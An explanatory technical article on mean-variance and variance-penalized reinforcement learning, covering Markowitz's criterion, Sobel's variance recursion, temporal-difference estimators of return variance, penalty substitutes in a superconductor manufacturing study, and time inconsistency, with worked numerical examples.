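# Mean-variance and variance-penalized reinforcement learning

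## The mean-variance objective and the setting it is used in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. "The most" ordinarily means the most on average. Mean-variance reinforcement learning adds a second aim: the agent's results should also differ little from one run to the next. The usual way to combine the two aims is to have the agent maximize

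E[G] − β Var[G].

Here G is the total reward from one run, E[G] is its average over many runs, and Var[G] is its variance, a measure of spread. The risk coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how much average reward the agent should give up to remove one unit of variance. This approach, also called variance-penalized reinforcement learning, grew out of portfolio theory in finance, and its uses now include manufacturing and process control.

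### States, actions and returns

Most work in the field models the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies, for each state, either an action or a probability for each available action.

As an example, a warehouse robot carries a parcel from the depot to the loading dock. The state is the robot's position. Each minute of travel earns a reward of −1, and arrival earns +12. The robot's only real choice is at the depot, where it chooses between a corridor and an aisle. The corridor always takes seven minutes. The aisle takes two minutes when it is clear, but half the time a forklift blocks it and a detour brings the trip to ten minutes.

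The return is the sum of the rewards over the trip, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A trip down a clear aisle earns −1 in the first minute and 11 in the second (−1 for the minute, +12 for arriving), so with γ = 0.9 its return is −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. Discounting matters most in tasks that never end, where a plain sum could grow without limit. The robot's trips end, so we can set γ = 1. The return is then 12 minus the number of minutes, which is always 5 for the corridor and either 10 or 2 for the aisle.

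J(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. From the depot, the policy "take the aisle" has J = 6 and the policy "take the corridor" has J = 5. An ordinary reinforcement learner would choose the aisle.

The variance is the average squared distance of the return from its own mean:

Var[G] = E[(G − E[G])²] = E[G²] − (E[G])².

σ²(s) denotes the variance of the return from a start in state s. The two possible aisle returns each lie 4 away from the mean of 6, so σ² = 16, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 4. The corridor has variance 0. These figures describe how much the total reward varies from trip to trip. Some methods instead penalize the spread of the individual rewards within a trip.

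### Markowitz's single-period problem

The trade-off between mean and variance comes from the economist Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz rejected the rule that an investor should maximize expected return, because under that rule diversifying is never strictly better than putting everything into the security with the highest expected return. Yet investors do diversify, and it is sensible to do so.

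Markowitz's replacement treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. ("Return" in finance means the profit on an investment over a period, whereas in reinforcement learning it means G.) If an investor puts a fraction wᵢ of the money into security i, the portfolio's mean is the weighted average Σ wᵢμᵢ, but its variance is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ, where the covariance σᵢⱼ measures how much securities i and j rise and fall together. Suppose two securities each have a mean of 8 and a variance of 400. Splitting the money equally between them keeps the mean at 8 but lowers the variance to 200 if they are independent, or to 300 if their correlation is 0.5. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance stays at 400. This is why Markowitz's example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities is poorly diversified, because railways tend to do badly at the same time.

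A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio has a higher mean return with no more variance, or a lower variance with no lower mean. Under Markowitz's rule, an investor should choose an efficient portfolio, but which one depends on the investor's preferences.

Markowitz's 1952 problem is a single decision for a single period, with the means and covariances taken as given. A reinforcement learning agent acts many times and has to learn the probabilities of outcomes as it goes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, connect the two with the example of a fund manager who cares about the mean and variance of the fund's one-year performance but can rebalance the fund during the year. The manager's criterion is still Markowitz's, but the repeated decisions make the problem an MDP.

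### Five ways to write the trade-off

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists four typical criteria. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the same list, except that its penalty is on the variance instead of the standard deviation, so the two lists together contain five criteria.

| Form | Problem | What the user sets |
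| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance limit | Maximize E[G] with Var[G] ≤ c | c, in squared reward units |
| Mean floor | Minimize Var[G] with E[G] ≥ m | m, in reward units |
| Variance penalty | Maximize E[G] − β Var[G] | β, in units of one over reward |
| Standard-deviation penalty | Maximize E[G] − k √Var[G] | k, a pure number |
| Sharpe ratio | Maximize E[G] / √Var[G] | Nothing |

Mannor and Tsitsiklis reduce both the variance-limit problem and the mean-floor problem to one yes-or-no question: is there a policy with mean at least m and variance at most c? Anyone who could answer this quickly could solve the first problem by adjusting m, or the second by adjusting c, until the answer changes.

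The Sharpe ratio measures expected profit per unit of standard deviation. It has no coefficient to tune, but it can become very large when the variance is near zero, even if the expected profit is tiny. The robot's aisle has a ratio of 6/4 = 1.5. The corridor's ratio is 5/0, which is effectively infinite, but a third route with a certain return of 0.01 would also have an effectively infinite ratio. Tamar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every policy has some minimum variance. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also points out that standard dynamic programming (planning by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones) does not apply to a ratio, because it handles expectations of rewards.

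### From a variance limit to a variance penalty

A standard device from optimization, the Lagrange multiplier, connects the variance limit to the variance penalty. Instead of forbidding policies whose variance exceeds c, charge a price β for each unit of excess:

E[G] − β(Var[G] − c).

For a fixed β, the term βc is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't change which policy is best. This leaves E[G] − β Var[G], and Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this step in *An Alternative to Variance* to get from the variance-constrained problem to the penalized one. To meet a particular limit, the user raises β when the resulting policy's variance is above the limit and lowers it when the variance is below. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020) notes that in standard portfolio problems the best policy's variance equals the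 limit whenever that is possible.

The link always holds in one direction: every solution to the penalty problem also solves some variance-limit problem. Suppose a policy maximizes the penalized score for some β > 0 and has variance v. No policy with variance v or less can have a higher mean, because it would then also have a higher penalized score.

The reverse holds in Markowitz's setting but fails for the robot. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) explains that in Markowitz's setting both forms trace out the full curve of efficient trade-offs. For the robot, suppose the user sets a variance limit of 8.25. The aisle's variance of 16 is over the limit, but the robot can flip a fair coin at the depot to choose between the aisle and the corridor. That policy has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of exactly 8.25, and it is the best the robot can do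 under the limit. No value of β makes it optimal under the penalized objective. The aisle has the highest penalized score when β is below 0.0625, and the corridor does when β is above 0.0625. At 0.0625 the two routes tie at 5, while the coin flip scores about 4.98.

An investor who splits money evenly between a safe asset worth 5 and a risky one with the aisle's odds also gets a mean of 5.5, but with a variance of only 4, because half the stake carries a quarter of the variance. The robot has to take one route or the other, and choosing by coin flip adds randomness. As a result, the pairs of mean and variance that an MDP's policies can reach need not form a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points). Tamar and colleagues prove this with an eight-state MDP. A user with a firm variance limit may therefore find that no β reproduces it.

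### The unit of β

In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing that matters, because the best policy stays the best. With a variance penalty it can change the answer. The mean grows by a factor of 10 and the variance by a factor of 100. Here is the robot with β = 0.05 in both cases:

| Rewards | Route | Mean | Variance | E[G] − 0.05 Var[G] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
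| Original | Aisle | 6 | 16 | 5.2 |
| Original | Corridor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 10 | Aisle | 60 | 1600 | −20 |
| Multiplied by 10 | Corridor | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The warehouse and the odds are the same, but recording rewards in a smaller currency unit has switched the best route from the aisle to the corridor. This happens because β converts variance, which is measured in squared reward, into reward, so β has units of one over reward. To undo the switch, the user must divide β by 10. With β = 0.005, the aisle scores 52 and the corridor 50.

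Luo and colleagues point out that squared returns can make the learning signal very large, and that shrinking all the rewards to fix this changes the trade-off the user asked for. A value of β chosen for one task also means little in another, where rewards may have a different scale. Penalizing the standard deviation avoids these problems because the mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor, and using the Sharpe ratio avoids them too. With a variance limit, the user would still have to multiply c by 100 if the rewards were multiplied by 10.

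### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

The robot can be unsure of its next return for two reasons. After three trips down the aisle, it has little idea how often the forklift is there, which is called epistemic uncertainty. After a thousand trips, it knows the odds well but still cannot tell whether the next trip will take two minutes or ten. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatory (or aleatoric). *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) makes the same distinction, where epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns and aleatory uncertainty persists even once the agent has learned the model of its environment. Tamar and colleagues call them "parametric" and "inherent" uncertainty, respectively.

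Var[G] in the mean-variance objective measures aleatory uncertainty, which is the spread of returns under the true probabilities, whether or not the agent knows them. An agent with a perfect model of the warehouse would still face a variance of 16 in the aisle, and a low Var[G] does not mean that the agent's model is right.

Some algorithms do not separate the variance of the return from uncertainty in the agent's estimates. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the objective E[G] − β Var[G] but replaces the variance with a substitute. One version of the method keeps several copies of the agent's table of estimated returns, trains each on a random half of the experience, and penalizes actions on which the copies disagree. The rationale is that noisy returns make the estimates less stable. That is plausible, but disagreement between estimates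 mostly reflects what the agent has yet to learn. With the shrinking learning steps assumed in the paper's convergence theory, the copies should come to agree and the penalty should fade, even though the forklift still blocks the aisle just as often.

The substitute can still be useful. A second version of the method, which tracks how much the estimates have moved during training, cut the standard deviation of episode returns by 63% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing. This is good evidence that the penalty steers an agent toward steadier behavior, but weaker evidence that the agent reaches the trade-off β was supposed to express. The convergence proof does not show that it does, because the proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, not that it match the true variance.

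### Why variance

Much of the appeal of the mean-variance objective is that it is familiar. Boyd and colleagues call Markowitz's method the dominant quantitative approach to portfolio construction in practice, and mutual funds routinely report Sharpe ratios. In engineering, variance measures something people already want to reduce. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturer who wants to deposit as much material as possible on a surface but also wants the components to come out alike. Variance fits this case well because it counts deviations in both directions, and too much material on one component is also a defect.

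Variance is also a single number, and estimating it does not require a model of the whole distribution of returns. Tamar and colleagues add that people seem to understand how to use it, and contrast it with exponential utility, an older way to express risk aversion, whose coefficient they find unintuitive. Panda and colleagues similarly argue that β is a transparent control. However, a limit on variance seems easier to interpret than β, because β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) observes that a limit often has a more direct meaning in an application, such as how much variability in delay a traffic system can accept, and that the user can then work out β from it. Boyd and colleagues likewise find a target level of risk easier to interpret than a risk-aversion parameter.

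The discussion so far leaves open whether an agent can find the best policy under the objective. The robot had only one choice to make, so comparing its options took a few lines of arithmetic. With many choices in sequence, the squared mean in the formula for Var[G] links outcomes that an ordinary planner could treat separately. It is also unclear whether an agent should pursue the objective at all, since a trip that goes unexpectedly well adds to the variance just as one that goes badly does.

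## Computing and learning the variance of a return

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and we want to know how much its returns vary from each state. The simplest method is to run many episodes from every state and compute the sample variance. This requires a huge number of episodes when there are many states, and it ignores how the variance at one state depends on the variances at the states that follow it. With an equation for that dependence, we can compute all the variances together, or learn them from far fewer episodes.

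### Sobel's recursion

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an equation of this kind for the mean, called the Bellman equation:

J(s) = E[R + γJ(S′)].

R is the reward for the next step and S′ is the state that the step leads to. Matthew Sobel's *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982) gave the corresponding equation for the variance. It follows from the law of total variance. Under this law, the variance of a random quantity equals the average variance that remains after part of the outcome is known, plus the variance of the mean as revised by that information.

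Here the news is the result of one step. The return is G = R + γG′, where G′ is the return from S′. Once R and S′ are known, the mean of G is R + γJ(S′) and its variance is γ²σ²(S′), because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Therefore

σ²(s) = γ² E[σ²(S′)] + Var[R + γJ(S′)].

The first term is the expected variance from later steps. The second is the variance from the next step itself, which can lead to states with different mean returns or give a random reward.

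For example, suppose γ = 1 and a state gives zero reward, then leads with equal probability to one of two states whose returns have means 4 and 0 and variance 1 each. The return from the first state has mean 2. The variance of that return is the expected variance of the next state's return, which is 1, plus the variance of the two means, which is 2² = 4, for a total of 5. With γ = 0.9, the variance would be 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

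Suppose the warehouse robot in the aisle finds out after one minute whether the forklift is there. Its return is certain from then on, so the later variance is 0 and the spread term accounts for all 16 units of variance.

Applying the recursion repeatedly turns the variance into a sum over time. If ρ(s) is the spread term at state s, then σ²(s) is the expected value of ρ(S₀) + γ²ρ(S₁) + γ⁴ρ(S₂) + …, starting from S₀ = s. So the variance is a kind of expected return, with ρ as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. This holds only for a fixed policy. An agent cannot use the recursion to find the best action, because an action that raises the expected return from one later state can also widen the gap between that state and the others.

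### Solving for all states at once

With a finite number of states and known probabilities, the recursion is a set of linear equations. Tamar and colleagues solved it for episodic tasks without discounting. Let P′ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, with the column for the end of the episode set to zero, since the agent earns nothing after that. If each state s has a fixed reward r(s), then

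J = (I − P′)⁻¹ r and σ² = (I − P′)⁻¹ ρ,

where I is the identity matrix and

ρ(s) = Σ P′(s′|s) J(s′)² − (Σ P′(s′|s) J(s′))².

Each entry of (I − P′)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one state in an episode that starts from another. The mean return is therefore the sum over states of expected visits times reward, and the variance is the same sum with each state's spread in place of its reward.

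Suppose a robot waits at a jammed door and receives a reward of −1 each minute. At the end of each minute, the door opens with probability 0.5, which ends the episode. There is one state, so P′ is the single number 0.5. The mean is −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2. The spread is 0.5 × (−2)² − (0.5 × −2)² = 1, and the variance is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. This matches the textbook variance of the number of fair coin tosses needed to get one head.

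In the discounted case that Sobel studied, the matrices are I − γP for the mean and I − γ²P for the variance, and both are invertible when γ is below 1. Without discounting, I − P is not invertible, and Tamar and colleagues had to prove separately that I − P′ is.

### Temporal-difference learning

An agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate J from experience. It could wait until each episode ends and average the returns, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate without waiting for the full return. The agent keeps a current estimate Ĵ(s) for every state. After a step from s to s′ with reward R, it computes the prediction error

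δ = R + γĴ(s′) − Ĵ(s)

and moves Ĵ(s) a small fraction of the way toward the new evidence, by adding αδ, where α is the step size.

In the example above, the correct estimate is 2, so δ is +2 when the next state has mean 4 and −2 when it has mean 0. These errors average zero, so the estimate does not change on average. Even an accurate value estimate still leaves errors, and their typical size reflects the randomness of the task.

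### Learning the second moment

The indirect way to learn the variance uses the identity Var[G] = E[G²] − (E[G])². Write M(s) for the second moment, E[G²] from state s. Squaring G = R + γG′ and taking the average gives

M(s) = E[R² + 2γR J(S′) + γ² M(S′)].

This is again a Bellman equation, with the first two terms as the reward and γ² as the discount. The agent can run one TD learner for J and another for M, then estimate the variance as M̂ − Ĵ². In the example, the two next states have second moments of 4² + 1 = 17 and 0² + 1 = 1. Their average is 9, so the variance is 9 − 2² = 5, as before.

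In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) developed this method for tasks with too many states for a table. They approximated J and M as weighted sums of features of the state, such as which part of a map it lies in. They approximated M rather than the variance because the equations for J and M are linear, whereas an equation for the variance contains squares of J. Their TD(0) algorithm adjusts the weights after each episode using one-step errors. Their LSTD(λ) algorithm uses a batch of episodes to estimate the coefficients of the linear equations, then solves them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the equations extend.

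The weights provably converge if the policy can always reach the end of an episode, every state has some chance of being visited, and no feature is redundant. A few features cannot represent every function, so the limit is approximate, but its error is at most a fixed multiple of the error from projecting the true J and M onto the features.

Their main test was a pinball maze, in which a ball must pass sharp-edged obstacles to reach a target while random noise disturbs its velocity. Each step gave a reward of −1. LSTD(λ) produced a map of the standard deviation over the maze from 3,000 episodes. For comparison, they computed the sample variance from 500 episodes at each of 2,500 points, or 1,250,000 episodes in total. They compared the two maps by eye and gave no figure for the loss of accuracy. The expected time to the target grew roughly with distance, but the map of the standard deviation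 showed that one area before the first turn was riskier than the point farthest from the target. The later journal version, *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016), added an option-pricing problem and again found a large saving over Monte Carlo estimation.

Bennett, Zaheer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Incrementally Learning Functions of the Return* that the same algebra works for higher powers of the return. Estimating each moment requires estimates of all the lower ones. In their test on a small grid with a cliff, the errors in the first five moments fell toward zero. Errors in the lower estimates bias the higher ones, and function approximation usually introduces such errors.

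This problem carries over from the mean to the second moment. The method does not ensure that M̂ is at least Ĵ², so the estimated variance can be negative. Tamar and colleagues showed this with a chain of 30 states in which the agent moves forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. When they fitted a straight line to J and a quadratic to M, the estimated variance was negative in the last two states. To prevent this, they solve for M under the constraint M̂(s) ≥ Ĵ(s)² at a chosen list of states. This worked in the chain, but it guarantees a nonnegative variance only at the listed states, and the estimates there can still be inaccurate.

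The subtraction is sensitive to small relative errors when the average return is large. Adding a guaranteed reward of 100 to the example leaves the variance at 5 but raises the second moment to 102² + 5 = 10,409. An error of 0.1% in M̂ then shifts the estimated variance by about 10, twice its true value.

### Learning the variance directly

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, avoided the subtraction. When the values are correct, the gap between a return and its mean splits into two parts:

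G − J(s) = δ + γ(G′ − J(S′)).

Now square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes because, whatever the first step was, the later gap G′ − J(S′) averages zero. This leaves

σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(S′)].

The squared prediction error δ² is the reward and γ² is the discount, so a second TD learner can take δ² from the first and learn the variance with the usual update. In the example, δ² is always 4 and the average later variance is 1, which again gives 5. If the variance estimates start nonnegative, they stay nonnegative in a table with ordinary step sizes, because δ² is never negative.

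Their method covers the λ-return, which mixes actual later rewards with the agent's own estimates and equals the ordinary return when λ = 1. The discount for its variance is γ²λ².

The derivation assumed correct values. To see how each method behaves without them, suppose that each of the two next states in the example ends the episode with one random reward, and that both second learners have converged while the value estimates are stuck at the numbers shown. The true variance at the first state is 5.

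| Value estimates | Indirect estimate | Direct estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 5 | 5 |
| First state 1 instead of 2 | 8 | 6 |
| First state 3 instead of 2 | 0 | 6 |
| First state 4 instead of 2 | −7 | 9 |
| Next states 3 and 1 instead of 4 and 0 | 5 | 3 |

An error in the first state's value estimate always raises the direct estimate by the square of that error, which is small when the error is small. The same error can move the indirect estimate in either direction, and by more. The last row favors the indirect method because the value estimates there don't distinguish between two different states. A better-than-expected first step therefore tends to be followed by more better-than-expected steps, so the cross term, which the direct method omits, no longer averages zero.

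Sherstan and colleagues show that if the squared value error and the cross term at a state are each at most ε, the direct recursion is off by at most 3ε there. This bounds the error from a single application of the recursion, but errors from later states can still add up.

### How the two methods compare in experiments

Sherstan and colleagues compared their method with VTD, White and White's 2016 indirect method. They used small tasks with a separate table entry for each state, so that function approximation would not affect the comparison. One task was a chain of four states leading to an end state, with rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other had several actions per state, a random policy, and discount factors that differed between states. They ran each basic setting 30 times and obtained the true variances by long simulation.

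In the chain, the two methods behaved similarly when the value and variance learners both used a step size of 0.001, but they differed when the step sizes were unequal. With a value step size ten times larger, the indirect estimate first fell well below zero, because M̂ started at zero and lagged behind Ĵ², whereas the direct estimate rose smoothly to the right value. With a variance step size ten times larger, both methods overshot, the indirect one by more. Even with Ĵ fixed at the true values, the indirect estimates were noisier than the direct ones.

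In the second task, they also tested the methods with inaccurate values. They added random errors to the true values, held the results fixed, and ran the variance learners for 80,000 steps in each of 120 runs. The indirect method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but fluctuated much more. The direct method's estimates tended to be too high, but it had the lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise.

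This result and the direct method's simplicity make a good case for using it by default. However, the errors in this test were independent random numbers, whereas function approximation produces patterned errors like those in the last row of the table above. Sherstan and colleagues left function approximation to future work, but they argued that the direct method's advantage should grow when returns are large, as in a helicopter task where a crash is penalized by a million points, because the second moment is then very large.

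### How quickly the indirect estimates converge

The early convergence proofs describe what happens after unlimited experience. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Sangadi, L.A. and Jagannathan, 2024) gives convergence rates for the indirect method with linear features and discounting. If the agent averages its later weights instead of keeping only the final ones, the expected squared error after t updates is of order 1/t, so four times as much experience halves the typical error. The influence of the starting weights fades exponentially. A high-probability version of the result also limits the chance of an unusually bad run.

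The cross term 2γR J(S′) makes this harder than learning the mean alone, because errors in Ĵ feed into M̂. As a result, the basic guarantee needs a step size that depends on task properties the agent does not know. Sangadi and colleagues remove this requirement while keeping the 1/t rate by adding a small term that pulls the weights toward zero and weakens as t grows.

The bounds measure distance from the algorithm's best-case limit, so they do not cover the error that poor features cause. They also assume that each observed transition is drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution, but successive steps of a real episode depend on each other. Sangadi and colleagues point to known constructions for extending the result to dependent steps.

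### Replacing the variance learner with the spread of value estimates

An algorithm can use a learned variance to update its policy. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) describes one built around a direct variance estimator, which is trained alongside the value estimator and has its own step size and errors. In September 2026, Panda and colleagues proposed dropping this second estimator and using the spread of the value estimates instead.

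The bootstrapping version trains ten copies of the table of estimated returns, each on a random half of the experience, and uses the sample variance across the copies as the penalty. The random-scaling version computes the penalty from the history of a single table. It keeps running totals of the differences between past estimates and their overall average, then averages the squares of those totals. Both versions cap the penalty.

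They tested the methods in a puddle world, a 12 × 12 grid with a goal worth 50 and a central region where rewards are random but average zero. An agent that maximizes only the mean return gains nothing by avoiding the region. With random scaling and β = 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, an 83% reduction, while the mean stayed between roughly 35 and 40. In a continuous version of the task, both methods cut the variance by 40–50%. The two methods performed about as well as the algorithm with a learned variance.

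The second test concerned the manufacture of superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a regression model to 58,240 sensor measurements from a production line and trained agents on the model. The agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater, and its aim is a high critical current, which is the most current the wire can carry without resistive loss. These are the results for random scaling, where the last column is the spread of the critical current late in an episode:

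| β | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Standard deviation of late critical current (amperes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 55.4 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 28.2 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 21.3 |

Compared with β = 0, setting β = 0.01 reduced the spread of the current by 74% and the spread of the return by 63%, while the average critical current fell by 6.3%. This is a large improvement in consistency for a modest loss in average critical current, but the results come from a simulator. Its designers added the noise by formula, making it larger near the limits of the heater's range and after abrupt adjustments, so a cautious agent had clear regions to avoid.

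The 63% figure also depends on the baseline. With β = 0 the penalty has no effect, so both versions should give the same results apart from training noise. Yet the baseline standard deviation was 6.78 in the random-scaling runs and 4.48 in the bootstrapping runs. Against 4.48, random scaling's 2.52 is a 44% reduction. Bootstrapping's best result was also a 44% reduction, so the two versions reached nearly the same standard deviation. However, bootstrapping was less reliable at a small penalty, raising the standard deviation to 5.55 at β = 0.01.

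Either version may measure something other than the variance of the return. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) call the aleatory kind "internal" variance and the epistemic kind "parametric" variance, and show that the parametric variance of an estimated value falls to zero as the data grow. In records from a mail-order firm, the standard deviation of the estimated profit per customer fell from 0.35 to 0.16 dollars as the sample grew from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transactions, though the extra data did not make any customer's purchases more predictable.

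Bootstrapping measures something close to parametric variance, so its penalty fades if the step size shrinks over time. If the step size stays at 0.1, the copies' estimates continue to differ, but a short calculation for a single repeated choice shows that their variance is only about 2.7% of the variance of the one-step learning target. For the robot's aisle, that is 0.43 instead of 16, and with a step size of 0.01 it would be 0.04. The penalty therefore responds to randomness in the task, but its size also depends on the step size, which is unrelated to risk.

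Random scaling is a more plausible way to estimate the variance of a return. Its formula estimates the number of updates times the variance of the averaged value estimate, a product that does not shrink with more data. If an action ends the episode with a random reward of variance v, and the agent takes it on a fraction f of its updates, this product is about v/f. It grows with the true variance, but it is ten times larger for an action with the same reward variance that the agent takes a tenth as often. The estimate also stays noisy in the long run, because under the central limit theorem that justifies the method, it converges in distribution to v/f times a random factor with mean 1/6.

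Panda and colleagues had to tune β separately for each method because it multiplies a different quantity in each. This difference may also help explain the last row of the table, where the standard deviation rose from 2.52 to 4.16 as β increased from 0.1 to 1. An agent that exactly maximized E[G] − β Var[G] would never choose a policy with higher variance when β increased. Panda and colleagues attribute the rise to a penalty so large that it outweighed the reward, but imperfect training could also produce it.

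The convergence theorem requires only that the penalty be bounded. It shows that the table-based algorithm's estimates converge to the unique solution of a penalized Bellman equation, but the proof treats the penalties as fixed numbers, so the theorem does not settle the question.

This equation subtracts a penalty at every later step, so making the penalty more accurate would not fix it. Suppose the robot walks down a long corridor to a door, where chance gives its return a variance of 16. The variance of the return is then 16 at every point along the corridor. The algorithm would subtract a penalty for those same 16 units at each step, so a longer corridor would look riskier even though the variance is the same. Sobel's recursion avoids this by adding only the new variance that each step creates.

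## Why the best policy cannot be planned one step at a time

Sobel's recursion gives the variance of a given policy. Dynamic programming, which finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP, can give the wrong answer when there is a variance penalty. In an ordinary MDP, it starts from the last step and picks the action with the highest expected return at each state, given the choices already made for later states. Those later choices never need to be revised. With 20 steps, one state per step and two actions per state, dynamic programming therefore needs only 20 comparisons to find the best of about a million policies.

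### What dynamic programming needs

Planning one step at a time relies on monotonicity, which means that improving the policy from a later state onward never makes the whole policy worse. Expected return has this property because J(s) = E[R + γJ(S′)] averages the later values with nonnegative weights, so raising one of them never lowers J(s). Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then switches to a better action wherever there is one, needs the same property.

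Variance lacks this property, because reducing it at a later state can increase it at the start. In the earlier example, the two equally likely next states had returns with means 4 and 0 and variance 1 each, and the variance at the start was 5. Replacing the continuation from the second state with one that has mean −4 and variance 0 lowers the variance at that state from 1 to 0. The expected later variance falls from 1 to 0.5, but the variance of the two means rises from 4 to 16, so the variance at the start rises from 5 to 16.5.

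The penalized objective has the same problem. With β = 5, the new continuation raises the score at the later state from −5 to −4 but lowers the score at the start from −23 to −82.5. The problem can also occur with a smaller β. Suppose the agent keeps the original continuations but can raise the mean of 4 to 6, with the variance still 1. This improves the score at that state for any β. At the start, the mean rises from 2 to 3 and the variance from 5 to 10, so the score falls whenever β is above 0.2.

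Sobel's 1982 paper gave the variance recursion and, as Prashanth and Fu report, showed that the operator behind it, the rule that computes a state's value from the values of later states, is not necessarily monotone. This rules out policy iteration. Prashanth and Fu's further claim that it rules out TD learning of the variance from this equation seems too strong, because for a fixed policy with known means, the spread term is constant and the recursion is monotone in the later variances. This is why the direct method of Sherstan and colleagues can work. Monotonicity can fail when a change of policy also changes the means.

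### Remembering accumulated reward

In an ordinary MDP, the agent doesn't need to track how much reward it has collected, because past rewards don't affect which action is best now. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-stage example to show that a mean-variance agent may need to track this total.

At the first stage, the agent can stop with nothing or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it reaches a second stage where it can take or decline a guaranteed reward of 1. The goal is the highest mean total reward with zero variance.

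If the agent's choice at the second stage cannot depend on the result of the gamble, the second reward is independent of the first and cannot cancel its variance of 0.25. The agent therefore has to stop immediately, with a mean of 0. An agent that remembers its accumulated reward can do better by taking the second reward only if the first was 0, which makes its total always 1.

This policy turns down a free reward after good luck. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider such behavior counterintuitive, and note that an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may even seek losses later to keep the variance small.

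Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, under a variance limit, a policy based on the time, the state and the accumulated reward can do as well as one based on the full history, provided that it can randomize. If it can't, remembering an otherwise irrelevant event can help, because the event can substitute for a coin flip. For example, suppose the agent enters a red room with probability 0.25 and another room otherwise, and earns nothing in either. It then chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, under a variance limit of 0.5. Always gambling would exceed the limit, but gambling only after the red room gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44.

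### Time inconsistency

If the agent in the two-stage example maximizes E[G] − β Var[G] with β = 3, always taking the second reward gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking it only when the first reward is 0 guarantees a total of 1, for a score of 1, so this is the best plan.

Suppose the gamble then pays 1. Neither action now involves any risk, and taking the second reward raises the total from 1 to 2. If the agent applies its objective again at this point, it will abandon the plan. This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is optimal at the start is no longer optimal for the same agent later.

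The law of total variance shows where the conflict comes from. Let Eₜ and Varₜ be the mean and variance given everything the agent knows at step t. Then

E[G] − β Var[G] = E[Eₜ[G] − β Varₜ[G]] − β Var[Eₜ[G]].

An agent that replans at step t maximizes only the part inside the first pair of outer brackets, Eₜ[G] − β Varₜ[G]. The last term penalizes differences between the situations the agent might have reached by step t. The agent ignores this term because it is already in one of those situations, and the others can no longer affect its return.

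Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, describe the same problem for a broad class of objectives that contain a nonlinear function of an expected value, such as the squared mean in variance. They point out that the meaning of "optimal" becomes unclear, because the best policy depends on the time and state from which one judges it.

### Committing to a plan or finding an equilibrium

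One response is for the agent to find the best plan at the start and commit to it, even when it would later prefer something else. The other main response is to look for an equilibrium plan. The agent at each step is modeled as a separate player who controls only that step's action. In an equilibrium, each player's action is best given what the later players will do, so no later self would change the plan.

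In the two-stage example, the later self always takes the second reward. An equilibrium agent foresees this, so it expects the gamble to lead to a score of 1.5 − 0.25β and compares that with 0 for stopping. A third, naive agent makes the best plan at each step without foreseeing that it will change its mind. These are the scores for each agent, judged from the start:

| β | Committed agent | Equilibrium agent | Naive agent |
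| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

With β = 8, the equilibrium agent refuses the gamble and gets nothing, although a plan exists that guarantees 1. It cannot use that plan because the plan requires declining the second reward, which the agent would accept when it reached that step.

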